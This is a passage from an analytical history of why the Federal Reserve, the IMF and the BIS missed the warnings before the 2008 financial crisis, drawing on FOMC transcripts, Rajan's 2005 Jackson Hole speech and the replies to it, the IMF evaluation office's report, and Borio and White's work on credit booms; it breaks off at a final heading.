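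The third assumption had evidence behind it. Bernanke had argued for it as an academic, with Mark Gertler, and the Federal Reserve's response to the dot-com crash of 2001 seemed to confirm it. But the bubble the members had learned from had not involved leverage and securitisation, as Golub and colleagues note. The near-collapse of Long-Term Capital Management in 1998, which did involve heavy leverage, would have been a better guide.

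The third explanation, that academic economics misled the Federal Reserve, is partly right. Committee members rarely cited papers or theories. The efficient-markets hypothesis, which holds that prices already reflect all available information, does not appear in the transcripts from 1996 to 2007, though many critics blame it for the crisis. But the staff followed academic fashion. Some earned points toward their pay for articles in leading journals, and the models then in fashion had almost no financial sector. The Federal Reserve's own model, FRB/US, treated housing mainly as a form of household wealth.

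Suppose, in round numbers, that American homes are worth $20 trillion and prices fall by a fifth, making households $4 trillion poorer. If households cut their spending by 4 cents for every dollar lost, spending falls by $160 billion a year, a little over 1% of a $13 trillion economy. That is unpleasant, but a central bank can hope to offset it by cutting interest rates. This kind of calculation leaves out banks that fail because they hold the wrong slice of a CDO, and lenders who panic because they can't tell which banks those are. In September 2007, after the crisis had begun, the research director David Stockton told the committee that much of what had happened in financial markets "doesn't even directly feed into our models".

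Golub and colleagues give the most weight to the fourth explanation, routine, by which they mean the committee's standing procedures for gathering and discussing information.

### The routines

The first procedure they blame is the go-around. Meyer wrote after leaving the committee that its meetings were "more about structured presentations than discussions and exchanges". If a member raises an awkward point, the next speaker gives a prepared report on the economy of Kansas or Ohio, and soon ten people have spoken since. Dissenters can speak in such a meeting, but they struggle to build on what others have said. In the June 2005 transcript, Olson's remarks come about a hundred pages after Bies's, although the two were describing halves of the same problem.

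The members also felt obliged to agree. They decide by majority vote but want to speak to the public with one voice, and they put a good deal of effort into doing so. At the December 2006 meeting, where Bies repeated her warning about mortgage securities, Bernanke spoke at length about whether the public statement should say that recent indicators "have been mixed". The wording matters because investors study every phrase, but discussing it leaves the committee less time for subjects on which no decision is due.

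Meyer joked that the Greenbook, which contained the staff forecast, was the thirteenth member of the FOMC. Golub and colleagues classified the members' references to it from 2005 to 2007 and found that about 59% agreed with it, 26% were neutral and 15% disagreed with it or criticised it. Without figures from other committees, it is hard to tell whether 15% is low. The Greenbook's coverage is more telling. The first part of the January 2006 edition, which contained the summary and the forecast, devoted 3 of its 51 pages to finance. Members who agreed with the Greenbook and members who disputed its growth forecast were equally unlikely to discuss CDOs.

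The local reports did little to correct this. In four Beige Books from 2005 and 2006, comments from manufacturers, shops and similar businesses outnumbered those from the financial sector by about seven to one.

Senior staff from the Fed's bank supervision division rarely attended the committee's meetings. Between 1996 and 2007 they came only to the meeting on Long-Term Capital Management, the 2005 session on housing and the last two meetings of 2007. In March 2008, the month Bear Stearns nearly failed, Eric Rosengren, Minehan's successor as president of the Boston Fed, said it was good to see some of them there and suggested inviting them more often.

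### Macroeconomics as a frame

The sociologists Neil Fligstein, Jonah Stuart Brundage and Michael Schultz offer a different account in a 2014 working paper, *Why the Federal Reserve Failed to See the Financial Crisis of 2008*, and a 2017 journal article, *Seeing Like the Fed*. Their account is based on the idea of a frame, the shared concepts and models through which a group decides what is relevant. They argue that the committee's members understood the economy through macroeconomics, the study of totals such as output, employment and inflation, which made it hard for them to connect foreclosures, the securities built from mortgages and the danger to the wider economy. Even after Lehman Brothers collapsed, the members showed surprisingly little recognition that a serious meltdown was under way.

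The researchers analysed all 72 regular meetings between 2000 and 2008 with a topic model, a statistical method that sorts a large body of text by subject without a list of subjects set in advance. The model treats each passage as a mixture of topics, and each topic as a list of words with a probability attached to each. The computer searches for the lists that would make the actual text most likely, which in practice groups words that tend to appear in the same passages. "Foreclosure", "mortgage" and "builder" might form one list, and "core", "inflation" and "energy" another. If about 70% of a speech's words fit the second list and 30% the first, the model scores the speech as roughly 70% inflation and 30% housing. The researchers choose the number of topics, 15 in this case, and name each one based on its words.

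A topic model has an advantage over counting keywords because nobody has to pick the words with the crisis in mind. In this case, macroeconomic topics dominated throughout, and the issues that made up the crisis appeared as separate discussions.

The method also has limits. Most topic models ignore word order, so they treat "there is a bubble, not sound fundamentals" and "there are sound fundamentals, not a bubble" as nearly the same. The result also depends on the number of topics. With five, housing and finance might merge, and with fifty, each might split into several. The most serious limit is that the method is designed to separate vocabularies, so housing and finance would probably come out as two topics even if the members discussed them together every time. It is more informative to check whether the two topics appear in the same speeches, and somebody still has to read the speeches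 to determine what the members meant.

Fligstein and colleagues read the committee's transcripts closely and concluded that the members never connected the issues. That seems right for the committee as a group but too strong for some of its members. In June 2005 Bies connected the terms of mortgages to the securities built from them and to the question of who was bearing the risk, and Olson made much the same connection the next day. Neither extended it to a run on the investment banks.

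The 2017 article also describes "positive asymmetry", the members' tendency to interpret uncomfortable facts favorably and to treat odd ones as marginal or normal. Golub and colleagues similarly report that members were more likely to say that derivatives stabilized the housing market than that they endangered it.

The members' training fits this account. By the second half of the 2000s, almost two-thirds of the Federal Reserve's top officials had doctorates in economics, including Poole, Lacker and Yellen, who were fairly relaxed in June 2005. Olson had been a banker, Guynn had spent his career inside the Federal Reserve without an economics doctorate, and Bies had managed risk at a bank in Tennessee, though she was also a trained economist. But Gramlich was an academic economist, and five people are too few to support much of a conclusion.

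For *Stewards of the market* (2020), the sociologist Mitchel Abolafia, who had studied the committee for years, analysed every meeting from the end of the boom in the summer of 2007 to December 2008 (Wansleben, 2020). Rosenblum (2021), in *Mitchel Y. Abolafia*, notes that the book contains few economic statistics, since its subject is how the members made sense of events. Abolafia argues that their assumption that markets correct themselves held them back at first, but that they later learned, improvised and averted a catastrophe. *Performative Decisions in Conditions of Systemic Uncertainty* (Pashkov, 2024) similarly argues that the members eventually succeeded because they overcame their entrenched ideas about the economy.

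This shows that a frame can change within months. Abolafia's earlier article *Framing moves* describes how participants in closed meetings challenge the prevailing frame and propose another. Rudebusch's "bubble policy" in June 2005 and Bies's question about market discipline both look like attempts of this kind, but neither caught on while house prices were still rising.

### Frame or routine

The June 2005 housing session is the best available test of these two explanations because the committee departed from its routines. It heard five special briefings instead of relying on the Greenbook, it talked at length, and senior supervisors were present. If routine had been the main obstacle, the warnings should have had some effect at this meeting. The members came away reassured, which suggests that the frame mattered more. The change of chairman also supports this reading. Bernanke ran the committee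 more inclusively than Greenspan, yet until trouble arrived in 2007 his meetings contained no more discussion of mortgage finance than Greenspan's had.

Routine better explains what happened between those meetings. After 1998, it was nobody's job to keep LTCM on the agenda. Someone also needed to be responsible for coming back with an answer to the question Bies asked in September 2005. A frame can make a worry look small when a member raises it, but the worry will look just as small a year later only if nobody follows up.

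The frame explanation is also harder to prove wrong. The researchers infer the frame from how members talked and then use it to explain why they talked that way. Because the law requires the FOMC to look after employment and prices, any topic model of its meetings would also show macroeconomics throughout. Baerg and Lowe (2018) used topic modelling on the transcripts from 2005 to 2008 to compare how much emphasis members placed on inflation and on jobs or output. That is a sensible way to study interest-rate policy, but it starts from the division of topics that Fligstein and colleagues see as the problem.

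Laarits et al. (2026) suggest another mechanism, which doesn't require the members to share a frame. They studied forecasts and arguments from more than forty years of FOMC meetings and found that each member had a distinct and persistent model of how the economy works. The group leaned toward whichever member's model best fitted recent data. This rule is usually sensible, but it works poorly for rare disasters because, until the disaster comes, the data keep favoring the people who say that all is well. In June 2005 house prices were rising and, as Olson conceded, few borrowers were behind on their payments. A member who worried about mortgages had a model that had been wrong, or at least early, for several years, so other members could discount his view without being lazy or biased.

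The 2008 transcripts make it hard to sort the members into those who could see the problem and those who couldn't. *Reading the Federal Reserve's 2008 Meeting Transcripts*, a 2014 post on the website of the economic research group Equitable Growth, names five people who broadly understood the situation that year: Yellen, Rosengren, governors Donald Kohn and Frederic Mishkin, and William Dudley, who ran the New York bank's markets group. Yet in June 2005 Yellen had suggested that financial innovation made houses a more attractive asset. The same post raises the question of whether Bernanke would have decided better if he had heard both sides in private and then announced the policy, as some earlier chairmen did. But Greenspan was also a dominant chairman, and he was no quicker to act on the mortgage market.

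Some of the officials involved have taken the sociologists seriously. John C. Williams, who had used simulations to counter Rudebusch's concerns in 2005, cited *Why the Federal Reserve Failed to See the Financial Crisis of 2008* in a 2014 speech on financial stability.

### What the transcripts leave out

All these studies depend on transcripts that the speakers knew would become public. A member hoping for a job at an investment bank would not mention it in an FOMC meeting, so the lack of evidence of capture in the transcripts is very weak evidence that there was none. A member who thought the committee was being complacent might likewise have said so only in private. Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018), in *Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC*, found that the way members spoke changed sharply after 1993, when they learned that the transcripts would be published. The researchers found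 signs of both better preparation and greater conformity, and judged the gain in discipline to be the larger effect.

Some of the most important decisions were also made outside the FOMC. The committee sets interest rates, but the power to write rules for mortgage lenders belonged to the Board of Governors, which meets separately. Gramlich's appeal to Greenspan in 2000 was private, so it would not appear in these transcripts however seriously Greenspan considered it. A low count of the word "subprime" is therefore weak evidence about what the governors discussed among themselves. Golub and colleagues suggest asking former members and staff how the work was done. Interviews would fill some of these gaps, though after the 2008 crisis few people are likely to remember that they had been unworried.

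## Raghuram Rajan at Jackson Hole, 2005

Two months after the FOMC's session on house prices, one of its members had to answer a warning in public at Jackson Hole, Wyoming, where the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City hosts a symposium for central bankers and economists every August. The 2005 meeting honored Alan Greenspan, who was about to retire. Kahn (2005) reports in *The Greenspan Era*, the bank's summary of the event, that participants universally praised his leadership of the Federal Reserve. Robert Rubin, a Citigroup director who had opposed Brooksley Born's review of derivatives in 1998, gave the lunch address.

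On the last day of the symposium, Raghuram Rajan, a University of Chicago economist who was then chief economist of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), spoke about thirty years of change in finance. He spoke for himself, and the IMF's own reports in those years were calmer. In the speech, *The Greenspan Era* (Rajan, 2005), he said that financial markets were "in extremely healthy shape" but that the changes might have raised the probability, still small, of "a catastrophic meltdown". In the abstract of the longer paper behind it, *Has Financial Development Made the World Riskier?* (Rajan, 2005), he also wrote that, on net, financial development had made the world "much better off".

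### Pay and hidden risk

Rajan's argument starts with how banks paid their managers. In the 1950s and 1960s, managers earned a mostly fixed salary, and regulation limited competition. A manager had little to gain from taking risks, and depositors might run if the bank looked badly managed, so bankers were very cautious. Rajan did not want to go back to this system, which he called very inefficient because customers had so little choice.

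By 2005 households had moved much of their savings into mutual funds, pension funds, insurers and hedge funds. The managers of these institutions need a reason to look for good investments, so their pay rises with their returns. Rajan described the typical hedge fund contract as 1% of the money under management plus 20% of the year's gains above some minimum, often zero. On a fund of $100 million, a gain of 20% earns the manager $5 million and a loss of 20% still earns him $1 million. If the two outcomes are equally likely, the investors gain nothing on average before fees, but the manager earns an average of $3 million, compared with $1 million if he keeps the fund's value flat.

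Mutual funds produce a milder version of the same thing. Their managers usually earn more when the fund is larger, and Rajan showed figures from the economists Judith Chevalier and Glenn Ellison in which money flowed quickly into funds after good years but left much more slowly after bad ones.

Investors know that a manager can raise returns by taking more risk, so they compare him with others who run similar funds. He can still look better than his rivals by taking a risk that investors can't see. The easiest to hide is a tail risk, a small chance of a very large loss that pays well the rest of the time. Suppose a fund sells guarantees against companies defaulting, which adds 2% to its return in a normal year but costs it 60% in one year out of 25. On average the strategy loses about half a percent a year. Yet the fund has an 82% chance of avoiding the loss in any five-year period, during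 which the manager seems to beat his rivals by two points a year at no extra risk.

Rajan had some evidence that managers did this. Hedge funds with strategies like LTCM's never lost more than 2.58% on average in any month from 1990 to 1997, but lost more than 6% in both September and October 1998. In 1994 several American money market funds, which savers treat as cash, nearly lost their customers' money on risky derivatives they had used to raise returns, and their parent companies had to bail some of them out. By 2005 some insurers and pension funds were selling guarantees against corporate default.

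### Herding and low interest rates

Comparison with rivals also encourages managers to copy each other. A manager measured against the S&P 500 share index is fairly safe holding the shares in the index, even when he thinks they are overpriced, because his investors will excuse a loss that everybody else has made too. A manager who bets against an overpriced market may be right, but his investors may leave before prices fall.

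Herding makes tail risk worse. When many managers buy the same assets, prices drift away from what the assets are worth, and a sudden fall becomes more likely. The guarantees have to pay out in that kind of event.

Low interest rates make both problems worse. If safe investments pay 5%, the hedge fund manager with $100 million earns $2 million without taking any risk. If they pay 1%, he earns $1.2 million, so he has more reason to gamble. An insurer that has promised its customers a fixed return may be able to keep the promise only by gambling too. The Federal Reserve had cut its main rate to 1% in 2003.

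### Why banks might not help

When other investors panic, somebody has to keep lending and buying. Banks did this in 1998, after Russia defaulted. Investors stopped lending directly to many companies and put their money in banks, which seemed safe. The banks then lent it to the companies that had lost their funding.

Rajan doubted that this would work as well next time. Banks could now sell most of the risk of an ordinary mortgage, so they had reason to make as many as investors wanted to buy, including risky "interest-only" ones. They typically kept the part that took the first losses, and they used the freed capital for more complicated business. His charts of bank earnings and of how close banks were to default showed no sign that banks had become safer. Banks also hedged the new risks by trading, which works only while others are willing to trade. In a panic, a bank might need cash at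 the same time as its customers, and lenders who couldn't judge its position might refuse to lend to it.

### The remedy and the limits of the forecast

Rajan suggested that regulators might require top investment managers to put part of their pay, say 10%, into the funds they ran and leave it there until a year after they quit. He warned that this was "no panacea", since LTCM's managers had owned large stakes in their firm. He also wanted regulators to look beyond banks to institutions such as hedge funds, and he wanted central banks to consider how low interest rates affect risk-taking.

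Rajan argued that investors had too little reason to demand such contracts themselves. Showy short-term results attract new money, which lowers a fund's costs per investor, so existing investors gain from them even though moving money from one fund to another does little for society. A manager who follows others into heavy losses can blame the market and find another job.

Rajan's warning was incomplete as a prediction of 2008. He gave no date, and the speech did not mention subprime loans. Its closing paragraph mentioned house prices as "one source of concern." A footnote in the paper said that credit ratings could mislead buyers of CDOs, but Rajan made little of it. He told the audience that nobody would know whether the worries were serious until something tested the system, which is close to what Greenspan had said about derivatives in 1998. But Rajan had described a way a crisis could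 happen, with banks and the sellers of guarantees at its center, and that part closely resembles 2008.

### Kohn and the Greenspan doctrine

Donald Kohn, a Federal Reserve governor who had already commented on a draft of the paper, gave the first prepared reply. Kohn (2005), in *Comments on Raghuram G. Rajan's Paper*, set out what he called "the Greenspan doctrine", the belief that private interest and new technology advance the general welfare in a stable economy. In this view, new financial instruments make each institution sturdier by letting it spread its risks and choose which ones to bear. The whole system becomes sturdier too, because borrowers can turn to more lenders. Under the doctrine, markets sometimes get things wrong, but private parties generally protect themselves well, and government rules can weaken this protection by encouraging people to rely on the government. Governments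 should therefore adopt a rule only if it is clearly better than private discipline.

That is a presumption about regulation in general, and by itself it doesn't settle whether fund managers' pay is an exception. But Kohn also argued that most asset managers work for institutions that expect to be in business for a long time and would suffer if their staff chased quick gains or disguised risks, so these employers should insist on sensible pay. This answered the argument about incentives directly and was plausible in 2005. Its weakness is that the employer also collects higher fees while a hidden risk is paying off. Kohn found Rajan's account of why private contracts fail unconvincing, but he did not address the point about new money lowering a fund's costs.

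Kohn also pointed out that output and inflation had become much steadier over twenty years. Between 2001 and 2003 share prices had fallen steeply and defaults had risen, yet lenders had gone on lending. The prices of financial assets had not become clearly more volatile, as they might have if herding had grown. These replies were relevant, and the last was a fair test of the herding claim, but they were weaker evidence about tail risk. A quiet year is nearly as likely when managers are hiding the risk of a rare loss as when they aren't, so its likelihood ratio is close to 1. The 2001–03 episode was better evidence because it was a real shock, although Rajan had already said in his speech that a shock to shares may do less damage than a shock to credit. Kohn added that options prices implied calm markets ahead, but those prices came from the same investors whose judgment was in dispute.

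He had a stronger objection to the remedy, which was that firms would find ways around a rule on pay and that such rules can backfire. In 1993 Congress changed the tax treatment of some executive pay, and companies responded by handing out stock options, which people later blamed for some of the corporate scandals of the late 1990s. This is a good reason to hesitate over Rajan's 10% rule, but it doesn't reduce the risk.

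Elsewhere Kohn replied to things Rajan had not said. He declined to share "Raghu's nostalgia" for a system dominated by banks and pointed to Japan, where such a system had failed badly. Rajan had written that he was not suggesting a return to those days. The comparison was still a useful reminder that the older kind of finance had its own disasters, but in speaking of "nostalgia" Kohn was describing Rajan's attitude. Kohn also rejected the idea that the Federal Reserve should make its policy less predictable to keep investors alert, though he did not attribute it to Rajan. He objected partly because this would be at odds with the "tradition of policy excellence" of Alan Greenspan, whose era the conference was examining.

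### Summers and Shin

Larry Summers, who had opposed Born's review as deputy Treasury secretary, criticized the paper's "basic, slightly Luddite premise" in the discussion, according to Walker's podcast interview with Rajan, *Raghuram Rajan*. The Luddites were English textile workers who smashed machines in the 1810s, so Summers was criticizing Rajan's attitude to progress. He also compared finance with transport. When trains and aircraft replaced walking and horses, people came to depend on a few large hubs and the worst accidents became worse, but hardly anyone would call the change a mistake.

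Summers used the analogy to air travel to argue that financial innovation had done more good than harm. Rajan had already conceded this, so Summers did not address his warning. Summers even granted part of Rajan's argument, because Rajan was describing a system in which the worst accidents get worse. The analogy also doesn't show that nothing needs doing, since air travel became safe partly because governments licensed pilots and investigated crashes.

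The other invited commentator, Hyun Song Shin, then a professor at the London School of Economics, sided with Rajan on the diagnosis. In *Has Financial Development Made the World Riskier?*, a commentary with the same title as Rajan's paper, Shin (2005) said he had "more sympathy" with the paper than Kohn did. He explained why with the example of the Millennium Bridge, a footbridge over the Thames that began to shake violently soon after it opened in 2000. When thousands of people walk at random, their sideways pushes should cancel out. But when the bridge moved a little, everyone adjusted their balance at the same moment, which pushed it further and made them adjust again. Engineers found that nothing seemed wrong until there were about 160 people on the bridge, when the wobble started.

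In a market, falling prices play the part of the moving bridge. Banks that value their holdings at current prices all see losses at the same time, and if their rules require them to cut risk, they all sell and push prices down further. In the stock market crash of 1987, some investors were following a strategy that required them to sell more shares the further prices fell. Shin's account extended Rajan's because it applies even if every manager has honest incentives. It also offered another explanation for the calm markets Kohn had cited, which might still have been below the threshold. Shin admitted that nobody knew where the threshold was, and that it might be too far away to worry about.

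He preferred Rajan's remedy to making trading more difficult, but called it a "non-starter" for the time being because courts would dislike interference in private contracts and a country that acted alone would only weaken its own financial industry. He thought an international agreement would be needed, and that support for one would depend on how bad the next crisis was. His objection was political and did not rebut the argument about incentives.

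### What rank did for the warning

Rajan's position got him an invitation, a place on the main program and two prepared replies, one careful and the other friendly, but no action on his warning. Kahn summarizes both sides fairly and reports that participants disagreed about whether markets had become riskier, and that some doubted that regulating managers' pay was wise.

Greenspan had warned in his opening remarks that investors seemed complacent and that "history has not dealt kindly" with the aftermath of long periods in which they asked little reward for risk. Kohn agreed that complacency was a worry. Rajan's audience could evidently accept that investors might be too cheerful, but found it harder to accept that firms' own pay arrangements produced the danger. Greenspan's doctrine relied on those firms to control it, and the audience had come to celebrate him. This explanation is an inference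 from the replies, and Kohn, at least, gave reasons he could have given on any other occasion.

### Rajan's later account

In the podcast interview, Rajan says he first meant to write about the good things that had happened in finance. Then, since academics "tend to be contrarian", he looked for something else to say and began to wonder where all the risk had gone. Before he left for the conference, he told his wife that the speech would make or break him. Afterwards he went up to Greenspan, who was "obviously not pleased", and heard two people from private firms tell Greenspan that he had to stop them taking these risks. Rajan thinks his critics believed that he opposed innovation and wanted to bring back tightly regulated banking. Others in the audience agreed with him but couldn't see what to do, because banks had already taken some of the risks.

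Rajan told these stories long after the crisis had proved him largely right, and such memories tend to become more flattering over time. He gave a less dramatic account earlier, in an interview with the Minneapolis Fed's magazine (Feldman 2009, *Raghuram Rajan*), where he traces the paper to the question of what business banks are in. If they make money by managing risk and have sold the easy risks, they must be taking harder ones, and the default measures seemed to fit that. The interviewer's introduction calls his analysis "dead on", but Rajan says he couldn't tell whether the risks were excessive and "never thought that we'd come to the current pass".

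Rajan is also easier on the regulators than many of his admirers are. He later ran India's central bank, and he told Walker that at any time perhaps fifteen people are warning that the sky is about to fall. One of them will almost always be right, and after a bank fails somebody will find a letter that reached an official along with 150 others like it. But officials could have checked part of his own warning. Insurance companies were selling credit default swaps in 2005 as if they would never have to pay, he told Feldman, and AIG "should not have been such a surprise to the Fed". Even officials who rejected his theory about pay could have asked the insurers how much protection they had sold.

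## The International Monetary Fund and the Bank for International Settlements, 2003 to 2008

Raghuram Rajan was the IMF's chief economist when he spoke at Jackson Hole. Warning governments about financial dangers is one of the IMF's main jobs, but from 2004 until the middle of 2007 it mostly reassured them. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS) in Basel, which is owned by central banks and does research for them, was more worried. Its economists had been publishing warnings since 2002, with little effect on policy.

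### What the IMF told its members

The IMF calls its monitoring of economies "surveillance". Its staff visit member countries, usually once a year, and write a report on each for the Executive Board, whose directors represent the member governments. Twice a year the IMF also publishes two global reports, the World Economic Outlook and the Global Financial Stability Report.

*IMF Performance in the Run-Up to the Financial and Economic Crisis* (2011) is the fullest account of how this went wrong. It comes from the IMF's Independent Evaluation Office, which works at arm's length from the IMF's management. The evaluators read public and internal documents from 2004 to 2007 and interviewed staff, directors and national officials. They trusted findings that several sources supported and dropped outlying views unless they found more evidence for them. Two background papers with the same title, Dhar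 (2010) on the United States and Peretz (2010) on the United Kingdom, supply much of the detail.

The evaluators asked whether the IMF had noticed the weaknesses that led to the crisis, and did not blame it for failing to predict the date or size. They still had the benefit of hindsight, and Dhar concedes that he compared the IMF only with the most perceptive outside analysts, which makes his verdict harsher. The study is therefore better evidence of how the IMF handled the facts it had than of how easy the crisis was to foresee.

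In April 2004 the World Economic Outlook called the prospects for the world economy "among the rosiest" in a decade. In April 2007, when American subprime lenders were already going bankrupt, it still forecast strong growth and judged that the risks had declined. The Global Financial Stability Report mentioned many of the right dangers, including complacent investors and complex securities that might become impossible to sell. But it gave no idea of their scale and surrounded them with cheerful conclusions. Many of the national officials whom the evaluators interviewed had read only the summaries.

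The IMF did warn loudly about one risk. The United States was buying far more from abroad than it sold and borrowing the difference, and the staff feared that foreign lenders would suddenly pull out, causing the dollar to collapse and interest rates to jump. When the crisis came, investors instead treated the dollar as a safe haven, and interest rates fell to new lows. The evaluators suspect confirmation bias, the habit of noticing only evidence that fits one's expectations, because the staff concentrated on the dollar and largely ignored signs of other trouble.

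### The American and British reviews

In 2006 the IMF staff who covered the United States estimated that house prices in 2005 had been 15 to 20% higher than the fundamentals justified, which is close to Joshua Gallin's upper estimate at the Federal Reserve. But their answer to whether there was a housing bubble was "probably not". They also tested how the largest American banks would cope with losses on property loans, and found that the banks' average capital ratio would fall by about one percentage point, from more than 11%. The test counted only loans that the banks had kept, and left out mortgage-backed securities because the staff assumed that banks could sell these at face value whenever they needed to. Many of the riskiest property loans were in those securities.

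In the United Kingdom, IMF staff had the information for a warning but did not connect it. In February 2005 they noted that houses might be 25 to 60% overvalued, which meant that prices would fall by 20 to 37.5% if they returned to their proper level. The staff worked out what a fall would do to household spending, but not what it would do to banks. A year later, an IMF review of British finance cited analysts who thought that prices would have to fall by 30 to 40% before banks came under stress. The review called such a fall highly unlikely, although the upper end of the 2005 estimates implied a fall within that range.

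The analysts' figure was also too optimistic. British house prices fell by 13% in the year to October 2008, and commercial property prices fell further. These falls helped cause serious trouble at the lenders Northern Rock and HBOS. The staff had been reassured that the average mortgage was only 40 to 50% of the home's value, but an average can hide a few lenders that specialise in much riskier loans.

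The staff did ask British regulators for more data on the off-balance-sheet vehicles in which banks held assets outside their own accounts. The Financial Services Authority, which supervised the banks, objected to the cost. The staff could not specify exactly what data they wanted, so they dropped the request. British officials later told Peretz that they would have been shocked to learn how much banks used these vehicles.

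### Four diagnoses

The evaluators give several overlapping reasons for the failure, most prominently groupthink, a term the psychologist Irving Janis made famous. They use it for the tendency of a close-knit group of similar people to reason from one set of assumptions without questioning them. Most IMF staff were macroeconomists who believed that market discipline would keep big banks out of serious trouble and that crises were rare in rich countries.

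Intellectual capture is a related problem, in which an overseer adopts the views of the people it oversees. The evaluators found that staff were sometimes in awe of the Federal Reserve and the Bank of England, which had more economists and better access to data on banks. In 2007 an IMF report on Britain had the heading "Convergence of the Authorities' and Staff Views is High." This agreement was weak evidence that the authorities were right, because the staff had largely relied on the authorities' own assessments.

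The evaluators also blame silos, meaning departments that did not share information. In a survey, almost half of respondents from the departments covering individual countries said they seldom or never used the Global Financial Stability Report. One senior official said the IMF operated "as little fiefdoms".

Finally, some staff held back their views. Several senior people told the evaluators that strong contrarian opinions could "ruin one's career". Others thought management would side with a large member government in any dispute, and knew of cases in which governments had asked the IMF to replace members of a visiting team. In October 2009 a department responsible for countries hit hard by the crisis surveyed its staff. Just under half agreed that managers considered and listened to their ideas. Only a fifth thought country teams learned enough from each other, and about 85% said poor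 incentives hindered work comparing countries. The survey covered only one department, after a public failure that gave staff reason to blame their managers, and there are no earlier figures for comparison.

Comparing what staff said in private and in public can help test some of these explanations against each other. Staff who shared a mistaken belief should have sounded equally calm in both settings, whereas frightened staff should have been franker in private. Peretz checked internal documents on Britain and asked both sides about their private meetings, and found essentially the same messages as in the published reports. What was said in the Board's confidential sessions on the world economy was also much like the public forecasts. This suggests that staff believed what they wrote about banks. Fear could still have kept them from raising awkward subjects at all, which neither the private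 nor the public record would show.

Some people at the IMF did not share this belief. In the fall of 2005 one department warned its colleagues that the worst bubbles last long enough for nearly everyone to believe in a "new paradigm". Most of the staff who reviewed the 2006 Global Financial Stability Report, along with management and many directors, doubted its conclusion that financial innovation had made banks more resilient. Their doubts had little effect, partly because reviewers usually saw a draft late, when its authors had already made up their minds. The IMF therefore acted on a consensus that was less worried than many of the people inside it. This resembles the Federal Reserve's problem with routines more than it resembles groupthink.

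The IMF screened emerging economies for crisis risk years before it screened rich ones. It began its Vulnerability Exercise for emerging economies in 2001, and the September 2007 round rated every country that later asked for an IMF loan program as medium or high risk. This is incomplete evidence that the test was accurate, since one that flagged every country would have done as well. Some senior staff and directors suggested including rich countries in 2003 and 2004, but the IMF did not do so until 2009. Some senior staff told the evaluators that it would have been uncomfortable to inform those governments of the results. When the staff ran the new version on 2006 data, it rated the United States, the United Kingdom and Iceland as high risk. They had designed it knowing what had happened, so this is weak evidence that an earlier version would have worked. But Iceland's risk was visible without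 a sophisticated test. The IMF staff report from that period called the country's prospects "enviable", although its banks had grown from about 100% of national output in 2003 to almost 1,000% and one director compared the country to a hedge fund.

### The staff's response

In a formal response, IMF staff accepted that they had failed to call attention to the growing risks and supported most of the recommendations, but they disputed parts of the diagnosis. They called groupthink "as much a description as an explanation" and said they had arguably considered contrarian views, but had wrongly judged the mainstream's much larger body of evidence to be stronger. Their criticism is fair, because if the only sign of groupthink is that a group agreed and was wrong, the word adds nothing to those two facts. The evaluators' case is better where they show what the staff failed to do with evidence they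 already had, as with the British house prices.

The staff also doubted that a more diverse workforce would have helped. Most financial experts of every background had missed the crisis too, and the people the evaluators named as having foreseen it were mostly macroeconomists with doctorates from American and British universities. The staff still favored hiring more financial experts, for reasons other than the crisis.

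The IMF's staff also disagreed with the evaluators about data. Supervisors had refused to share information on individual banks, which the staff argued could have shown whether securitisation was spreading risk or concentrating it. The evaluators had already pointed out in their report that much of the available data had gone unused, and that a lack of data had not stopped the IMF from praising securitisation. In April 2008, without any new access, the IMF estimated that financial firms could lose nearly $1 trillion. Senior officials in some rich countries called the estimate alarmist. Better data might have changed the staff's minds, but not having it was a reason to be less confident than they were.

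The last important dispute was about false alarms. The evaluators wanted the IMF to err more often toward emphasizing risks. The staff feared that this would lead to routine lists of dangers that nobody took seriously, and several directors agreed. Greenwood and colleagues' figures support this concern, since loosening the red-zone rule caught more crises but nearly tripled the false alarms. National officials already complained that IMF reports were a "laundry list of warnings, with no prioritization". They wanted the IMF to say how likely and how urgent each risk was, which does not require more warnings.

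### Borio and White's argument

In 2002, Claudio Borio, a senior economist in the BIS's economics department, and Philip Lowe published a paper arguing that low inflation can accompany a dangerous boom and may even help to hide it. Borio and William White, who ran the department, presented the argument at Jackson Hole in August 2003, two years before Rajan spoke there.

When people trust a central bank to keep inflation low, firms and workers are slower to raise prices and wages in good times. Strong demand then shows up first in borrowing and in the prices of houses and shares, so a central bank that watches only inflation sees no reason to raise interest rates. Meanwhile, rising house prices give owners more security to borrow against, the new loans push house prices up further, and few borrowers default. When house prices fall, the debts remain. Banks make losses and lend less, and the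 central bank may face a recession in which consumer prices are falling and interest rates are already low.

Borio and Lowe looked for signs of such a boom in past banking crises. They measured how far private debt, as a share of national income, had risen above its trend. If the trend was 102% of income and debt was 112%, the gap was 10 points. They did the same for asset prices, calculating each trend only from data that officials would have had at the time. A large gap in only one measure could be harmless, since debt may grow because banks are reaching new customers, and share prices may rise because companies are doing well. Large gaps in both were a much better signal. The red zone that Greenwood and colleagues described twenty years later works similarly.

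The indicators could show that a country was in danger, but not when the crisis would come. Borio and White concluded from them that central banks should sometimes raise interest rates during a credit boom even if inflation was on target, a policy known as "leaning against the wind". They also concluded that supervisors should look at the whole financial system and make banks build up capital in good years to use in bad ones.

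### The central bankers' reply

Most central bankers accepted that booms could end badly but thought interest rates were the wrong tool for preventing them. Alan Greenspan argued in 2002 that only a rise in rates large enough to cause a serious downturn would stop a bubble. Ben Bernanke, then a new governor at the Federal Reserve, said that year that a central bank should use "the right tool for the job", which meant interest rates for the economy and supervision for the financial system. On this view, if a bubble burst, the central bank could clean up afterward.

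An example shows why they thought so. A buyer with a $200,000 mortgage pays an extra $2,000 a year if the rate rises by one percentage point. If she expects the house to gain 10%, or $20,000, she will still buy it. But the same rise makes borrowing more expensive for a factory owner who has nothing to do with housing. Central bankers also doubted that they could recognize a bubble better than buyers and sellers could.

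The timing made the advice harder to follow. Between 2000 and 2003 the Federal Reserve had cut its main rate by 5.5 percentage points to help a weak economy, and it feared falling prices like those that had followed Japan's property crash. Peretz reports a similar argument about Britain, that higher rates might have pushed inflation close to zero or below and strengthened an already worryingly strong pound.

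These were good reasons not to raise interest rates, but they did not make the boom safer. The central bankers' argument that supervision was the right tool implied using it. Dhar makes this point about the United States, arguing that low rates, rising house prices and growing household debt should together have prompted stricter mortgage lending rules. The Federal Reserve's policy committee discussed supervision in June 2005 and largely dismissed it. In July 2008 the IMF staff blamed the lending excesses more on supervision and regulation than on monetary policy. If that is right, Borio and White were correct about the danger, though the central bankers were largely correct that supervision was the tool to address it.

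### Why the warning had so little effect

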